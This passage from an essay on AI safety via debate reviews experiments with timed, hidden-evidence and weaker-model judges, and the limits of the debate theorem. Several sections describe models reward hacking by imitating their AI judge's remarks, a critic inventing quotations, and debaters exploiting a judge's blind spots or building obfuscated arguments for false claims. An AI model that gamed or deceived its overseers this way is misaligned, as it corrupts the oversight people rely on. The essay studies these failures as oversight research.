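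Aaronson's essay gives this defence some support. An exponential algorithm that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be much faster in practice than a polynomial one that takes *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps. Complexity theorists accept polynomial time as a standard for efficiency because such extreme cases have turned out to be rare.

The same essay also explains why small ratios make a poor basis for a theory. Aaronson argues that a gap like the one between *n* steps and 2*n* steps is too sensitive to "mundane" choices about the model and to the available technology. The ratios in timed experiments are small in this sense:

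| Setting | Judge's effort | Effort to do the task in full | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-turn debate study | 10 minutes over two judgements | 20 minutes | 1 to 2 |
| Sandwiching study | 5 minutes | 15 to 30 minutes | 1 to 3, up to 1 to 6 |
| 90-second study | 90 seconds | 20 minutes | 1 to 13 |
| Counting primes below 2¹⁰⁰ | About 100 additions and a primality test | About 10¹⁵ steps | Very roughly 1 to 10 trillion |

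A gap of this size hardly existed for the speed-reader in the sandwiching study. A search box would find the words "bounty hunter" in seconds in a text of almost any length. In the prime-counting example, a judge who worked a thousand times faster would still be far from able to finish the full count.

A ratio also means little unless the hurried judge is about as accurate as the full reader. In the 90-second study, judges who saw a debate were much less accurate than unhurried readers, even though they chose between two options instead of four. The debate in that study therefore did not make 90 seconds a good substitute for 20 minutes.

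Suppose a better form of debate achieved this and kept the ratio at 1 to 13 for longer texts. A judge would then need 96 minutes for a 320,000-word novel that takes 21 hours to read. This would be very useful, because one judge could check thirteen answers in the time it now takes to check one. But the judge's time would still grow in proportion to the text, whereas the theory predicts that the ratio will keep improving as texts get longer if Bob can refute a false claim by pointing to a page. The defence is therefore a good reason to run timed experiments for their practical value, but a ratio measured at only one length can't confirm the prediction about growth.

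### A design that would measure growth

The following experiment is illustrative, and its timings are assumed. Two debaters have read a text and disagree about how many of its pages mention bounty hunters. Alice states a total, and they repeatedly halve the text, as in the debate about primes, until one 250-word page is left. The judge reads that page.

Each round takes the judge 30 seconds, and reading is at 250 words a minute.

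| Length of text | Pages | Rounds | Time for the rounds | Time including the last page | Time to read everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 words | 20 | 5 | 2.5 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 20,000 words | 80 | 7 | 3.5 minutes | 4.5 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 80,000 words | 320 | 9 | 4.5 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| 320,000 words | 1,280 | 11 | 5.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 21 hours 20 minutes |

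Quadrupling the text's length adds two rounds, or one minute, to the judge's work. Full reading takes about 6 times as long as judging for the shortest text and nearly 200 times as long for the longest.

The procedure closely follows what Canetti and colleagues call a certifiable sum. It catches a false total the same way the debate about primes does. Their protocol runs twice, once with each prover making the claims, so the learner checks two points in all.

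The experimenter should not use the same time cap for every text length, because judges would start to fail on longer texts simply for lack of time. At 30 seconds a round, a 90-second cap allows three rounds, enough to reduce a text of 2,000 words to one page. A five-minute cap allows ten rounds, enough for 256,000 words. It would be better to let judges take as long as they like and measure how much time they need to reach a fixed accuracy, such as 90%.

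At each length, the experimenter would randomly assign judges to work with the text alone, with Alice alone, or with both debaters. Alice would give the true total in half the debates. The screen would show the claims still in dispute, so that the judge's memory does not add another limit. Aaronson asks whether even pencil and paper should count in assessing what an unaided human mind can compute, so the experimenter should report any such help.

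These results would favour the theory as an account of human judges:

- Judges with both debaters need about one more minute each time the text becomes four times longer, and their accuracy stays the same.
- Judges with the text alone need about four times as long.
- Judges with Alice alone also need much more time for longer texts, because a single false page becomes harder to find.

It would count against the theory if judges with both debaters needed time in proportion to the length of the text, or if their accuracy fell as the texts got longer. But a fall in accuracy could come from imperfect play or judging, which extra time might not fix. If Bob or the judge makes a decisive mistake in 2% of rounds, about 90% of five-round debates will be free of such mistakes, but only about 80% of eleven-round debates will be.

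Four lengths would be enough to tell logarithmic growth from linear growth, but not from every other kind of slow growth. If the time for the rounds grew as *n*^0.19, for example, it would match the table to within about 16 seconds at every length, and differences in people's reading speeds would change the times by much more than that. The experiment could therefore only begin to answer the question Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open, whether debates between real language models show logarithmic growth.

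Counting mentions is also about the easiest kind of question for this method, since the counts for two halves add up to the total. The experimenter could repeat the study with questions about motives, using the same texts and judges. If the judges' time grew slowly with the length of the text for counts but in proportion to it for motives, the limit on debate would come from how well a question divides into parts. Both versions would test whether people can carry out the halving on which the theorem's proof relies, but not the theorem's claim about PSPACE, because a person can answer both kinds of question by reading the whole text.

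## Hidden text, weaker models and short shifts as other stand-ins for the bounded judge

Besides capping judges' time, researchers have approximated a bounded judge by hiding evidence from the judge, using smaller AI models as judges, and having each person work for only a few minutes on a much longer task. Each method satisfies some of the theorem's six premises but not others.

### Hidden pixels

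In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues also reported a small experiment with hidden evidence, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Two programs see an image that the judge cannot. One claims the correct digit and the other a wrong one. They take turns revealing one pixel each, up to a total of four or six. The programs cannot misreport a pixel, but they can choose pixels that mislead. The judge then decides which of the two digits fits the revealed pixels better.

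Irving and colleagues trained the judge, a neural network, to recognise digits from a few random pixels, and kept it fixed during the game.

| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar can change its claim | Debate, liar must commit to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column is a demanding test because Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits, and counted the image as a loss for the honest player if the judge chose the wrong digit in any of the nine games.

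Commitment matters because a liar who can change its claim may claim an 8 if some pixels are revealed and a 3 if others are, so the honest program has to rule out every wrong digit at once. In the debate about primes, Alice likewise has to state her total before Bob chooses a half.

This game comes closer to optimal play than any experiment with human judges can. Before each move, the programs explored 10,000 possible continuations and tested them on the actual judge. Against such strong play, the judge's remaining errors were mostly on 4s and 5s, which it was easily persuaded were 9s and 8s. Irving and colleagues suspect the cause was a rule that let the programs reveal only pixels with ink on them. With blank pixels allowed, an honest program could have disproved an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 has ink.

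The judge in the MNIST experiment has enough computation, since networks of this kind recognise nearly all the digits when they see the whole image. The experiment therefore replaces a debater who "thinks better" than the judge with one who "knows more". The theorem's judge lacks only time, but extra time would not help a judge who cannot see the evidence. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never revealed.

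However, debaters may not need to reveal much. Irving and colleagues also built a version for people, in which the hidden image is a photograph of a cat or a dog and each debater may reveal only one pixel. Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. If Alice lies about the colour of a pixel, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so when he doesn't, the judge can believe her. The judge learns about many pixels after seeing at most two. Irving and colleagues played this game only informally, but found it extremely difficult to lie to a judge when both debaters knew how to play.

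### A hidden story and a price on extra rounds

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid a whole story from the judge instead of a picture. Nineteen people at New York University, twelve of them from its debate team, served as both debaters and judges. They used hard questions from the QuALITY dataset, each with one right and one wrong answer. The debaters could read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted, which the software verified. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per round, including up to 250 of quotation. The judge could ask questions and decided after each round whether to continue.

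Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates. With a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, they were right 74% of the time (p = 0.04).

Hiding the story solved a problem with the 90-second study, where judges who had only the story already did clearly better than chance. Here, in 91% of debates, judges initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so they had to rely on the debaters. Michael and colleagues suspect that the judges in the earlier study learned so much from skimming that they paid little attention to the arguments. Their own judges could study the arguments for as long as they liked. A typical session came to about 1,000 words, which takes four minutes to read at 250 words a minute, longer than the earlier study's 90-second limit.

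But if a debate could go on forever, the debaters might eventually quote the entire story, and the judge would know as much as they did. Michael and colleagues therefore took 0.05 points from the judge's score for each extra round. The score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Before the penalty, a judge who was certain of the correct answer scored 0, one who gave it 50% scored −1, and one who gave it 25% scored −2.

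We can work out when another round was worth the points deducted for it. A judge who is 80% sure, and whose confidence is accurate, scores −0.72 points on average, compared with −0.47 at 90%. Going from 80% to 90% therefore gains 0.25 points, which equals the deduction for five rounds. A judge who is already 99% sure can gain at most 0.08 points, so it makes sense to request at most one more round.

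The penalty discouraged the judge from closing the gap by having the debaters quote the whole story. The stories averaged 27,700 characters and the debaters could quote 500 in each round, so quoting an average story in full would take 56 rounds and the judge would lose 2.75 points. The judge would lose only 1 point by giving each answer 50% at the start.

This penalty discourages judges from taking more time by deducting points for each round, instead of capping their time. A judge under a 90-second cap loses nothing by using the full 90 seconds but then has to stop. Under the penalty, a judge could spend longer on a difficult question and always had time to finish a check. A judge could even think about one round for an hour without losing points. The penalty was also mild because points affected only the judge's place on a leaderboard, while judges were paid by the hour.

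A round of debate usually raised the judge's score by more than the penalty for that round. The average gain before the penalty was 0.09 points, compared with 0.01 for a round with a single adviser. Judges with an adviser finished with −1.24 points on average, so they would have scored higher by answering 50% immediately. Judges of debates averaged −0.89.

Nevertheless, judges often stopped too soon. In a third of the debates they got wrong, they stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds, before the other side could respond to what had convinced them. A penalty for continuing can therefore end a debate before the decisive reply, much as a cap can. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring an extra round in these cases, or rewarding correct answers more.

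Their main result has some weaknesses. They added the single-adviser condition about four months after they began collecting debates, and the participants changed over time. When GPT-4 argued in place of people, accuracy was 78% with debate and 80% with an adviser, so debate had no detectable benefit. Even the human debaters were far from optimal. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater failed to make good use of important evidence.

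Hiding the story, like hiding the pixels, does not limit the judge's computation, so it is a flawed stand-in for the polynomial-time judge. It better matches the 2026 theory of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, which counts the bits a judge reads. Debaters revealed an average of 3.5% of the story, or about 970 characters.

### Models as judges in 2024

Using AI models as judges makes experiments much cheaper, and researchers first tried it with stories hidden from the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models debate QuALITY questions for three rounds. The paper compared judges who had no help, judges who heard from a single adviser and judges who saw a debate.

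| Judge, without the story | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues describe these judges as equal to the debaters in ability, except that the judges could not see the story. One judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which was also the model used for the strongest debaters. They list this equal ability as a limitation, since future systems may also differ from their supervisors in reasoning or other skills. They also note that the 2018 proposal was stricter, because its judge decides the debate by checking one small part of the argument, while their judges had to weigh a whole transcript.

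The less capable judges handled long transcripts badly. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell significantly when debates went beyond two rounds. In the theorem, extra turns let a judge settle more questions, but this assumes the judge can use every turn.

A few months later, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) objected in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that hiding the text limits the judge "artificially". They wanted the gap between debaters and judge to come from differences in ability, so they had Gemini Pro 1.5 debate nine kinds of task, including mathematics, code and logic, before judges of different strengths. On most tasks the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

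Debate consistently beat a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. But when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate was hardly better than letting the judge answer alone. With debate, GPT-3.5 improved slightly and Gemini Pro 1.0 did not improve significantly, while Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better without it. Gemini Pro 1.5 also did better without debate when the debaters were copies of itself, although the judge and debaters were then equally capable.

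In 2024, debate produced large gains only in experiments that hid evidence from the judge, where debaters could help just by quoting the right passage. It showed little or no benefit in experiments without hidden evidence, which were closer to the theorem because the theorem's judge can read the whole question.

### Whether a smaller model lacks computation, knowledge or skill

A smaller model usually does less computation for each word it reads or writes. It also tends to know fewer facts and to be worse at reasoning and weighing arguments. A smaller model used as a judge therefore has a mixture of these weaknesses, while the theorem's judge is limited only in computation.

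Even the difference in computation between two models is only some fixed factor, like the difference between 90 seconds of reading and 20 minutes.

The cleanest way to limit only a model's computation is to keep the same model and shorten its reasoning. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this as part of a larger experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, replaces the human rater in RLHF with an AI judge. The system in training may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is called reward hacking.

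The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard mathematics problems. The model played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who criticised it, usually in at most 100 words. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, gave eight verdicts on each exchange. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. The judge never changed, and the researchers used the true answers only to measure progress.

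When Alice trained without Bob, her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. She had learned to insert remarks that imitated the judge, and these appeared in about 90% of her solutions before training was a third complete. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on the true answers.

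The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written verdicts to fewer than fifty words, when some had previously run to 3,000. The model had the same knowledge but much less room to reason. Among the studies with AI judges, this is the closest counterpart to a time cap.

Debate helped the weakened judge more than the full-strength one. The weakened judge's verdicts deteriorated fastest when Alice trained alone and more slowly when Bob could criticise her. They held up best when Alice could also reply to Bob. With that reply, her accuracy nearly matched her accuracy with the full-strength judge and no reply. The reply had given no advantage with the full-strength judge. This is the direction the theory would suggest, with more debate making up for less computation by the judge.

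The debates looked much less like the theory. Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution, and she answered with capital letters and accusations. Bob should have lost immediately when he did this, since a judge could look for the quotation in the solution, but the weakened judge was easily swayed. The rules also made the final check hard, because the judge had to rule on Alice's answer rather than her reasoning. Even if Bob showed that a step was wrong, her answer might still be right, and the judge might have to solve the problem to find out.

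More computation does not always help a judge. In the 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues had judges reason step by step before deciding, which either left their accuracy unchanged or reduced it. They suggest that a weak judge may then rely on its own reasoning over the debaters' better reasoning.

Carro and colleagues measured the accuracy of both AI and human judges before and after the debate, which makes it easier to separate a lack of knowledge from the judges' other weaknesses.

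| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Every change in the table is statistically significant except Claude Sonnet 4's. The human figure before the debate is low partly by design, because about half the participants held a mistaken general belief about their topic. With a single adviser, people's accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change.

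Gemma-3-4B was the smallest of these models, but before the debate it gave the right answer far more often than the people did. The debate then led it to change many correct answers to wrong ones. Its main weakness as a judge was therefore in weighing arguments, which a test of its knowledge alone would have missed. Carro and colleagues chose their judges using general benchmark rankings, which combine many abilities. They argue that this captures a broader gap than hidden information does. Using these rankings also makes it hard to tell which ability is responsible for a result.

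Skill at checking claims seems to matter a great deal. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. The stronger model proposed a solution, and a second copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. The weaker model could see the whole problem and the solution, and judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this setup with one in which a single adviser defended its own solution.

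They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones.

| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the instructions |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 |
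| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 |

The gap in solving ability does not explain where debate helped. Among the three code pairs, the gap was 8.5 points for the pair that benefited, and 13.2 and 8.7 points for the two that did not.

Elasky and colleagues found two better predictors. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check what the critic said. With code, for example, a critic can name an input on which the program fails, and the judge can trace the program on that input. Bob did the same in the circuit debate when he named a setting on which two circuits differ.

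Elasky and colleagues reviewed the correct verdicts of the judge gpt-oss-20B and found that it had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of them when there was no critic. With a critic, this fell to between 16% and 31%, and the judge mostly summarised what the two sides had said. It could evidently have checked more often, so its poor result came at least partly from how it used its computation.

The theorem avoids this problem by assuming a judge that always carries out the right check. Elasky and colleagues had only five pairs of models, so they cannot show that their two conditions hold generally. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so their separate effects are unknown. They also found that rebuttals after the critic's first statement added almost nothing. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues found a benefit from a rebuttal, but they were training the debaters, and only the weakened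 judge benefited.

### Ten-minute shifts

The methods described so far limit a judge who works on the whole question. Another method is to limit each person to a small part of the question and let the number of people grow with the task. Ought, a research organisation that studied how to split up difficult thinking, tried this in 2018 in an experiment called Relay.

The first player had ten minutes to work on a mathematical programming puzzle. The next player then took over the notes and code for another ten minutes, and so on until someone found the answer. One person working alone would have needed roughly 20 to 90 minutes. The 98 people who signed up made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles, about 47 hours of work in total, and solved four of the puzzles.

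This low figure does not prove that the puzzles were impossible to split up. The average puzzle received only seven shifts, or 70 minutes, and 15 of the 40 had fewer than five. Some players also could not have solved the puzzles even with unlimited time. Ought regarded the work as exploratory and mainly wanted to learn how to run informative experiments of this kind.

The players' difficulties are more informative. Many tried to make as much progress as possible in their ten minutes, and it took them several attempts to learn that leaving clear instructions for the next person was more useful. They also could not be sure that the strangers before them had made no mistakes. In the longest chain, 41 people worked on one puzzle, and an error in a single line of code survived to the end because ten minutes was too short to understand the whole program and find it.

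An opponent who had studied the whole program could have pointed to the faulty line, but in Relay nobody had more than ten minutes at a stretch.

Without an opponent, short shifts also take a lot of human time. A task split in half ten times has 1,024 parts, which would take people about 170 hours at ten minutes each. In a debate, the debaters would choose which half to dispute ten times, and the judge would check only the one remaining part.

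Relay models the theory better than a time-capped reader in one respect, because each contribution stays the same length while the total work can grow with the task, as it does when a debate has more turns for longer questions.

In a second series of experiments, called Mosaic, Ought had participants break reading-comprehension questions into trees of smaller questions, usually with 90 seconds for each piece. Questions that would take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours. Ought concluded that the 90-second limit caused "frantic action" and might be making the problem harder than necessary. It came to prefer limiting the amount of text, for example to 400 characters into and out of each piece. A text limit is close to a limit on the number of bits a judge reads, and it gives people time to think about what they have read.

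### The stand-ins compared

None of these methods provides an error-free judge or debaters with unlimited computation. They differ in the theorem's other assumptions.

| Stand-in | What it limits | What it keeps, at least in part | What it drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time cap on a reader | Total time | A limit on the judge's time | Time that grows with the question, a guarantee of finishing the last check, optimal play |
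| Hidden pixels | Evidence | A fixed judge, near-optimal play | A gap due to computation, turns that grow with the question |
| Hidden story with a price on rounds | Evidence and, through the price, rounds | Time to finish each check, no fixed number of turns | A gap due to computation, optimal play |
| Smaller model | A mixture of computation, knowledge and skill | A fixed judge that sees the whole question | A gap due to computation alone, a reliable last check |
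| Same model with less room to reason | Computation | A fixed judge with a limit on its computation | Computation that grows with the question, a reliable last check |
| Ten-minute shifts | Time for each contribution | Total work that grows with the task | Debaters, and so any opponent to point out errors |

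## What results with timed judges can and cannot say about the theorem

Experiments with timed judges usually report the percentage of verdicts that were correct. The case for debate as a safety method rests on three separate claims, and a low percentage bears on each differently, so it is not necessarily evidence against debate theory.

### Three separate claims

1. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal debaters reach the correct answer. This is the theorem of 2018.
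2. Lying is harder than refuting a lie. The proposal of Irving and colleagues rests on this empirical claim.
3. People judge debates well enough. The theorem implies that some level of judging ability is sufficient, but Irving and colleagues did not know whether people reach it.

No experiment can refute the theorem, which is a mathematical result about a judge that makes no errors. A debate among people that goes wrong shows only that the people or the rules did not meet the theorem's conditions.

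A timed experiment can test whether people judge well enough, at least for the judges, questions and time cap it used. It also gives some evidence on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the two are difficult to test separately, because a lie can succeed when the honest debater has no good reply or when the judge fails to recognise one. To tell which happened, an experimenter could show the debates that the lie won to experts with no time limit. If the experts find a sound refutation in the transcript, the judge was at fault.

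### Why null results leave the theorem intact

In both studies by Parrish and colleagues, adding arguments to the quotations did not make timed judges more accurate. But those debates had only one or two statements per side, while a debate over the number of primes below 2¹⁰⁰ takes a hundred rounds. The 90-second study had no replies at all, so the judge had to weigh two whole cases, whereas in the theorem the debaters narrow their disagreement until the judge has one easy thing to check.

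The writers were also far from optimal play. They had not practiced against these judges, and nobody knows whether a better argument for the right answer would have won.

The results do count against the more modest hope that hurried people will judge better after reading a paragraph in favour of each answer. This matters for anyone designing a debate for busy raters.

Suppose a future study instead finds that timed judges become much more accurate when they see a debate. This would be encouraging evidence about human judges, but it would not confirm the theorem, which is already proved. It also would not show that debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, because a reader with no time limit could have answered the study's questions alone.

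The success might also be due to weak liars. According to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, the question for an experiment is whether the *winning* strategy is honest. If the experimenter picks debaters at random, honesty may appear to win only because nobody has yet learned to lie well. Suppose there are ten possible lies, and the judge always rejects nine of them and always accepts one. If liars choose at random, the judge is right 90% of the time. A debater trained to win would always tell the lie the judge accepts, so the judge would always be wrong.

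The article suggests letting debaters practise against each other and keeping those who win most often. Even then, a better strategy might exist that none of them has found.

### Choosing questions that test debate

The 2019 article lists nine criteria for a good experimental task, the last two of which are optional or ideal. Timed questions about a story meet some of them easily.

| Criterion | Timed questions about a story |
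|---|---|
| Experimenters know the true answer | Yes, from readers with no time limit |
| The false answer is plausible | Yes, if it has tempted earlier readers |
| The debaters know more than the judge | Yes, if the cap prevents a full reading |
| A definitive argument is longer than the debate allows | Depends on the question |
| The judge can check some facts | Only if there is time to find the passage |
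| Nothing gives the liar away | Mostly, since judges read finished text |
| Enough questions, judges and debaters | Yes |
| The task involves known biases | Mostly not |
| The task is realistic | Partly |

The fourth criterion matters most for interpreting results. If one debater can write out a complete proof within the limit, the judge can check it without an opponent. The task is then an NP question in the theorem's terms, and it doesn't test whether debate adds anything.

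In the 90-second study, each side had at most 1,250 characters, including quotations, which is easily enough to prove that a story mentions bounty hunters. The QuALITY questions that seem to need a third of the text, or about 9,000 characters, are a better test, and an experimenter could report the results for those questions separately.

A time cap cannot make an unsuitable question suitable. Suppose a definitive argument fits into the debate but takes two minutes to read. Judges with a 90-second cap may get the question wrong, and it will then look like a hard case for debate even though they only needed another half minute. To meet the fourth criterion, the experimenter has to shorten the debate or choose a question whose definitive argument is longer.

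Time pressure on the debaters creates a different problem. In the game about a hidden picture of a cat or a dog, the judge can ask each player to spend 15 seconds naming as many details as possible. The honest player can describe the picture, while the liar struggles to invent details fast enough. This exposes the liar, but it would probably not expose an AI system, which may be able to lie fluently at any speed.

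### Judges above and below a threshold

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes debate as an amplifier. A judge who can recognise a good argument but could not have thought of it reaches better answers with debaters. But debate may lead to worse answers if the judge readily accepts whatever confirms a prejudice, because the debaters learn to appeal to that prejudice. If so, debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability.

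The article presents this only as an intuition. Debate could help a little across a wide range of judge abilities, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges often fall below it.

There is some evidence of a capability threshold for AI judges. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) ran tests on code, logic and mathematics and found that debate did better than a single adviser only when the weak judge was above a certain level of capability. Nobody has established a comparable threshold for people.

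If the model holds for people, a time limit could push a competent judge below the threshold at which debate helps. Debate could then show no benefit at 90 seconds and a large one at ten minutes. An experimenter could test this by comparing judges with and without a debate under several time limits between 2 and 20 minutes. The benefit of debate should rise sharply somewhere in that range, though the rise would look gradual if the threshold differs between questions.

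A judge may also fail for reasons that have little to do with time. The 2019 article describes an informal debate on whether two complexity classes are probably equal. The judge, a layperson who was present throughout, picked the liar because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater did not realise this and so never corrected the misunderstanding. In the next attempt, the judge could ask questions.

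### A small error rate and a choice of lies

Suppose that when Alice takes a false step and Bob objects, the judge still sides with Alice 5% of the time. The judge is quite reliable if Alice has only one false step available. But suppose she can choose among 20, any of which would win her the debate if the judge accepted it, and the judge's mistakes about them are independent. The chance that the judge would reject all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. An optimal debater knows which steps the judge would accept, so she has about a 64% chance of being able to win with a false one.

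| Judge accepts | 1 false step to choose from | 5 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of false steps | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% of false steps | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 10% of false steps | 10% | 41% | 88% | Over 99.9% |

To keep the risk at 5% when Alice has 20 false steps to choose from, the judge could accept only about one false step in 390.

This calculation assumes that Alice can predict the judge's mistakes. If the mistakes are momentary lapses, she can't, and any step she picks has a 5% chance of passing. But a debater that has trained against a judge may learn much about the judge's blind spots. Kenton and colleagues saw this when their model learned to fool an AI judge by imitating its remarks.

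If a shorter time cap raises the error rate from 5% to 10%, the chance that Alice has a winning lie rises from 64% to 88%. An experiment with ordinary writers, who do not know the judge's blind spots, would miss most of this increase. It might show accuracy on false steps falling from 95% to 90%, which looks like a small loss for the time saved.

The theorem limits how much work the judge can do but assumes that the judge makes no mistakes, however little time it has. A person given less time may become careless as well as gather less information. Shortening the time limit in an experiment may therefore change both how much work the judge can do and how often the judge makes mistakes, and the theorem accounts only for the first.

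People also make predictable errors when they have plenty of time. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. They set a minimum time for each turn instead of a cap. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. The device moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

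The study could not establish an effect for any single device. Liu and colleagues also screened the manipulated debates, keeping only those that swayed at least one of six AI models and pushed none the other way. This screening makes the debates less typical of what people read, but a debater trained to win would select even more strongly for arguments that sway the judge.

### Training, panels and noisy judges

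One reply is to find or train better judges. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* draws an analogy with forecasting, where some amateurs stayed accurate for years with limited time and information. Brief training also improved ordinary forecasters, with a benefit still measurable one to two years later. Some people may judge debates equally well under time pressure, but someone would have to find them.

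In *Debate update*, a follow-up to the work on cross-examination, Barnes and Christiano report that workers from an online platform had judged physics debates poorly, at least partly because of inattention or weak reasoning. The researchers began to accept only people who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. This gave them careful judges who did not know the answers. Selecting judges this way is a better way to create a gap than a time cap, which can make judges less careful as well as less informed.

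Another reply is to use several judges and let the majority decide. The next table repeats the calculation for 20 false steps, assuming that each judge has different blind spots and that Alice knows all of them.

| Judges | Chance of a winning lie if each accepts 5% of false steps | If each accepts 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 88% |
| 3 | 14% | 43% |
| 5 | 2% | 16% |

Three judges with 90 seconds each use as much human time as one judge with four and a half minutes. Even if the longer time cut the single judge's error rate from 10% to 5%, the chance of fooling that judge would be 64%, compared with 43% for the three hurried judges. But if haste makes all the judges overlook the same things, a panel of any size is no better than one hurried judge, and the chance of fooling it stays at 88%.

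Carro and colleagues found some benefit from panels of human judges. With weighted voting, human accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result among their methods for combining judges. None of these methods significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges, even with larger panels. When similar judges discussed a case, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than incorrect ones. The pattern reversed in diverse panels, which fits the idea that panels help most when their members make different mistakes.

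A third reply is to use the version of doubly-efficient debate in which the debaters predict how human answers vary. This handles disagreement and momentary lapses, but it takes the raters' average opinion as the standard of correctness. Suppose 75% of experts would notice a flaw in a study if they had half an hour, but only 30% would notice it in 90 seconds. If the judge consults hurried experts, the honest prediction is 30%, and the debate will reproduce their oversight. Consulting more hurried experts makes the 30% estimate more precise but doesn't correct the oversight.

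### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A debate can also fail when the judge makes no mistakes. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an obfuscated argument, a long argument in which both debaters know there is an error but neither knows where.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. Alice falsely claims that it has no prime factors other than itself. She picks a number X and makes two statements: no such factor is smaller than X, and none is larger. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number has factors, so he knows one of her statements is false. To tell which one, he would need to know something about where the factors are, and finding them is far harder than proving that they exist. If he guesses, Alice splits the range he chose and he has to guess again. He will probably end up disputing a true statement, which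 the judge will correctly accept.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would be a problem in a real debate, because Bob could explain to the judge why factors are hard to find. They worried more about the physics questions they were studying. They could construct obfuscated arguments for all of them, and saw no easy way to tell these from honest arguments, which could also be long and depend on every step.

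They give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. Alice chooses a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these must be wrong, but Bob can't tell which without knowing whether A is true. Alice can defend each in the same way, which gives four statements with one error among them, then eight, and so on.

After ten rounds of this there are 1,024 statements, one of which is false. If checking a statement takes 90 seconds, a judge with a 90-second cap has about a 0.1% chance of finding the error by checking one at random. With five minutes, the judge can check three, which raises the chance to about 0.3%. Checking them all takes more than 25 hours. Giving the judge more time therefore solves the problem only if the judge can read nearly the whole argument, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

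The theorem avoids this problem by giving the debaters unlimited computation. Bob could then factor RSA-2048 and point to the false statement. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have only polynomial time, we can trust only answers in the class MA, where one debater can write out a full proof that a randomized polynomial-time judge can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the same failure in recursive debates, where Bob may have to check every step Alice wrote to find the wrong one.

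Obfuscation is therefore a counterexample to the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and it doesn't depend on any weakness in the judge. It is unlikely to explain the null results with timed readers, because a writer who has read a 5,000-word story can usually find the passage that contradicts a false statement, but it could matter a great deal in debates about physics or large programs. If judges do badly there, an experimenter should ask the honest debaters whether they knew where the error was before concluding that the judges needed more time.

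### Prover-estimator debate

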